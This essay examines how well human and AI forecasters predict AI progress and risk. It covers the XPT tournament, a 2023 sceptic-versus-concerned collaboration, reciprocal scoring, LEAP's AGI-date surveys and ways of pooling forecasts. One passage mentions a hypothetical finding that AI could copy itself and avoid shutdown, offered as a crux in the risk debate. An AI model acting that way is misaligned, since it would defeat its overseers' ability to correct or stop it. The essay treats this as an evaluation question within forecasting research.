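The best argument for trusting a good short-run record is that short-term and long-term forecasts often come from the same view of AI progress. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will automate coding from how fast time horizons are doubling and how long a horizon AI would need. In 2026 Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, put the doubling time at 4.5 months. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the necessary horizon, at 80% success, from three years of work to one because Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model had impressed him.

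Suppose the right threshold is one year of work, or about 2,000 hours. AI's time horizon would have to double a little over nine times from the three hours that METR measured in May 2026. That would take three and a half years if the horizon doubles every 4.5 months and seven years if it doubles every nine. Raising the threshold to three years of work would add only seven months at the faster pace. The date in a model like this depends heavily on the rate of progress, which is what short-run questions test.

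Short-term accuracy is weaker evidence for a longer forecast when more steps separate what was tested from what is being forecast. Over the 18 months that Todd reviewed, most forecasters underestimated what AI could do but were right to expect little effect on economic output and jobs. Someone with an excellent record on benchmarks might still have wrongly assumed that economic effects would quickly follow.

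Extinction forecasts are even further removed from the short-term questions. In a survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Experts gave 2% and 6%. (These figures differ from the earlier ones because not everyone answered the survey.) Experts also thought AGI by 2070 was somewhat more likely, at 20% compared with the superforecasters' 13%. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% and changed nothing else, their estimate of extinction risk would have risen to about 0.29%, closing less than 4% of the gap. This calculation is rough because medians don't combine exactly, but it shows that most of the disagreement was about what AGI would do once it existed.

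A short record can even favour the worse forecaster. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, imagines a world with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year. Until one happens, forecasters who say roughly 0% score better than those who say 2%. That world has about an even chance of going 34 years without one, longer than any forecasting tournament has run.

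Sempere adds that people with good short-run records disagree with one another about AI. His own forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more transformative change from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. Readers therefore can't decide which good forecasters to follow on AI from their general records alone.

### Sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find events that would bring AI-risk sceptics and people concerned about AI risk closer to agreement before 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the eight-week project, which involved 22 people who disagreed strongly. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group had 11 domain experts, whom the project found through the effective altruism community and staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy.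 The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The two sides learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but they barely converged. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4.

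Participants then looked for cruxes, questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments but would take a real demonstration seriously. The concerned group would worry less if years of progress passed without one. But based on the participants' own forecasts, the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 1.2 points on average.

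The average is small partly because the answer that would change the estimate most is also the less likely one. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person who puts the risk at 25% and thinks a question has a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, while the more likely answer would raise it to 29.7%.

Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes. The XPT's results on MATH scores and an Olympiad gold are evidence of this kind, and neither side expected such results to change its view of the risk much, whichever side forecast them better.

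The groups agreed on much of what people usually argue about. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They parted over what would happen next:

- how long AI would take to become far more capable than people in every relevant way
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
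- whether killing everyone would remain difficult
- how well society would respond

Small differences on several such steps multiply into a large one. The concerned group's final estimate was about 170 times the sceptics', a gap that a 3.6-fold difference on each of four steps would produce.

The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed less about the risk over longer periods. For the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as a halving of the population, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the many species that died out after humans arrived. Nothing due by 2030 directly tests either starting point,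 and Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much to trust people's forecasts for 2100 if their forecasts for 2030 prove right.

### Scoring people on others' forecasts

For dates like 2100, the XPT paid participants for predicting what other participants would say. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why this might encourage accuracy. In the paper's method, organisers split forecasters with strong records into two teams and pay each person according to the squared distance between their answer and the other team's median. Someone who expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth should do the same.

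The incentive can also lead forecasters to stick with a careless answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if all three give the same number. If everyone says zero, nobody gains by switching alone to a carefully researched estimate of 500 million. The method therefore needs at least one person who is known to work hard, and a shared belief that hard work leads to the same answer.

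This method worked about as well as paying for accuracy in an experiment with only ten questions, on subjects such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases, all less than four weeks ahead. It did slightly worse on a second measure, which used people's full range of forecasts. The experiment can't show that the method works for forecasts about 2100.

The mathematical argument also assumes that nobody's information is biased. Suppose each forecaster's best estimate is

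estimate = truth + shared error + personal error

Averaging many forecasts cancels individual errors but leaves any error the forecasters share. If people are paid for agreeing with the average, the most profitable answer therefore includes the shared error. The superforecasters, for example, forecast that the largest AI training run would cost $35 million, which was too low. If the organisers had paid people for agreeing with that forecast, someone who knew the real cost would have earned most by answering $35 million.

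Karger and colleagues reply that strong forecasters have been well calibrated on many subjects, so assuming they are biased is a poor strategy. That defence is weaker for AI, because the superforecasters underestimated all four of the XPT's published AI results.

They have a separate answer for private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, there is only a 0.5% chance that all of them miss it. This reasoning applies to an obscure article, but not to a model's test results that a company has kept secret, because people can't find those by searching.

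In the XPT, participants gave their own forecasts separately from their predictions of others' forecasts, so they could report an unpopular belief without losing the prize. But it is dangerous for analysts to use the prediction scores to decide whom to believe, because a high score shows that someone understands other forecasters, who may all be wrong. The 20% of superforecasters who best predicted others gave a median extinction risk of 0.088%, and the five best-scoring AI experts gave 0.24%, far below the 3% for AI experts as a whole. The most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. This may reflect poor judgement about AI, or only that their friends and colleagues were unusually worried.

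### AGI dates in spring 2026

By spring 2026 the two groups hardly differed on when AGI would arrive. In LEAP's eighth survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Both dates come with a condition. The organisers first asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80% in both groups. They then asked when this would happen, assuming that it did. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must meet two requirements:

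1. It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job.
2. Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The experts' 2050 therefore doesn't mean an even chance of AGI by 2050. Multiplying their conditional probabilities by 80% gives:

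| By the end of | Experts' chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. The definition is also demanding, because AI does not count as AGI while it still trails good professionals in even one occupation. Since the question depends on a vote, panellists also have to forecast how strictly their colleagues will read the definition.

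In the survey after the XPT, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, while their LEAP answers imply about 40% by 2047. Part of the change may come from the definition, because the earlier question described AI that could fully replace human labour, which might include physical work. The two surveys also had different respondents. But when LEAP asked the same people an identical question about AI's importance nine months apart, their answers moved in the same direction.

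Choosing between the groups now makes very little difference to the expected date of AGI. Their dates differ by three years, while the experts' 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart. But the groups' agreement is weak evidence that the date is right, because both saw the same model releases and read much of the same commentary. Both also underestimated progress on several of LEAP's early benchmark questions.

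Forecasters who agree on when powerful AI will arrive can still disagree about how dangerous it will be. Participants in the 2023 collaboration gave nearly the same probability of powerful AI by 2100, but their probabilities of existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 170.

### Pooling, weighting and correcting

Pooling forecasts is the simplest way to use both groups. *Crowd Prediction Systems* says it helps because people hold different information and because their random errors partly cancel. The second benefit shrinks when people make the same errors. If two groups' AGI dates are each typically off by ten years, their average will be off by about seven if the errors are independent, but by nine and a half if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Taking medians improved the XPT's short-run forecasts, but averaging two groups that both expect slow progress will still produce a forecast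 of slow progress.

Analysts should combine the groups' medians, not everyone's individual answers, or the more numerous superforecasters will decide the result. For small probabilities, they also have to choose a formula:

| Forecasts to combine | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% and 3% (XPT, extinction) | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.12% and 20% (2023 collaboration, existential catastrophe) | 10% | 1.5% |

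In the second row, the choice of average changes the answer more than sixfold. An ordinary average suits a reader who thinks one side is right but can't tell which, because a 50% chance of a 20% risk is a 10% risk. The geometric mean treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally large errors. It suits a reader who thinks the truth probably lies between the two sides. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention would act quite differently on 10% and on 1.5%, so it should know which formula produced the number.

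Giving more weight to forecasters with better records has worked well when many questions have been settled. *Research summary prediction polling* reports that in the IARPA tournaments, the Good Judgment Project's formula for combining forecasts was 35% more accurate than an unweighted average, although weighting by record was only part of that formula. According to the blog Entropic Thoughts, which summarises a 2021 study by Satopää, Tetlock and others, most known ways of improving forecasts work by reducing random variation in people's judgements. Shared bias, which was the main problem with the AI forecasts, is harder to remove.

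Forecasters' accuracy on AI benchmarks should only slightly change a reader's estimate of extinction risk. Starting from even odds, the earlier calculation gave about 73% confidence in the experts' view of AI progress. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that being right about progress carries over to being right about extinction, and otherwise trusts both groups equally. The experts' weight is then 0.2 × 73% + 0.8 × 50%, or about 55%. Weighting the XPT's estimates this way gives an extinction risk of 1.8%, compared with 1.7% for a simple average. For forecasts of capabilities over the next year or two, the experts' weight could stay close to 73%, because their record is much more relevant there.

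Correcting for a known bias can make a much larger difference. If both LEAP groups still expect half the true pace of progress, the experts' 24-year wait from 2026 should be 12 years, which moves their conditional median to 2038. But forecasters learn, so a correction based on their old mistakes may adjust for the same mistakes twice. Todd says he had corrected two of his own errors by the end of 2025 and his later forecasts were better. He now thinks his median forecast for leading AI companies' revenue, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may have been too optimistic.

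Forecasts of economic output and employment did not share the bias, so it would also be a mistake to apply one correction to everything. LEAP's definition of AGI falls between these forecasts and the biased ones, because it requires a product for sale at a limited price that does well in every non-physical occupation. A reader might reasonably move the AGI date earlier by less than the full correction, and should revise the correction each year as new questions close.

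### AI forecasters

By 2026, AI systems could also give forecasts, often in minutes. Companies build these systems by adding research tools and instructions to models such as Claude or ChatGPT. By July, several scored as well on ForecastBench as the superforecasters' 2024 forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, one system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median even on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

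Good Judgment objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, although team discussion is an important part of how they forecast. It also saw signs of copying, because GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard in August. After allowing for the number of tests, none had clearly beaten the market price that came with the question. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

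Metaculus ran a more direct comparison in early 2026, with new forecasts from both sides. Its ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points a question, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. The difference was not statistically significant, and had been 20 points a year earlier. This suggests that the best specialised systems were about as good as top humans on general questions. General-purpose models with simpler tools did worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one of Metaculus' own bots came 33rd among the 54 people who forecast most regularly in its spring cup.

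Almost all of this evidence covers events weeks or months away. The questions in Metaculus' spring test, for example, closed between January and May 2026. For longer periods, there is evidence that forecasters agree but no proof that they are accurate. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked two AI forecasters for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7% and the other 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for years, and systems that rely on similar models and use the same websites may agree without being right.

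Forecasts of AI risk also depend on conditional questions, such as how likely extinction is if AGI arrives by 2070. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models in about 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer models may be better. The institute is now using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can forecast the effect of a decision. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with history.

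Nobody seems to have thoroughly tested AI forecasters on AI progress, and Alexander lists this among the open problems. The little evidence available is discouraging. In the summer of 2026, both AI forecasters and top human forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and AI solved at least one within months. A single miss at 5% proves little, but human forecasters had been underestimating AI progress in the same way since 2021. AI systems learn from what people write and often consult human forecasts, so they may have picked up this bias instead of correcting it.
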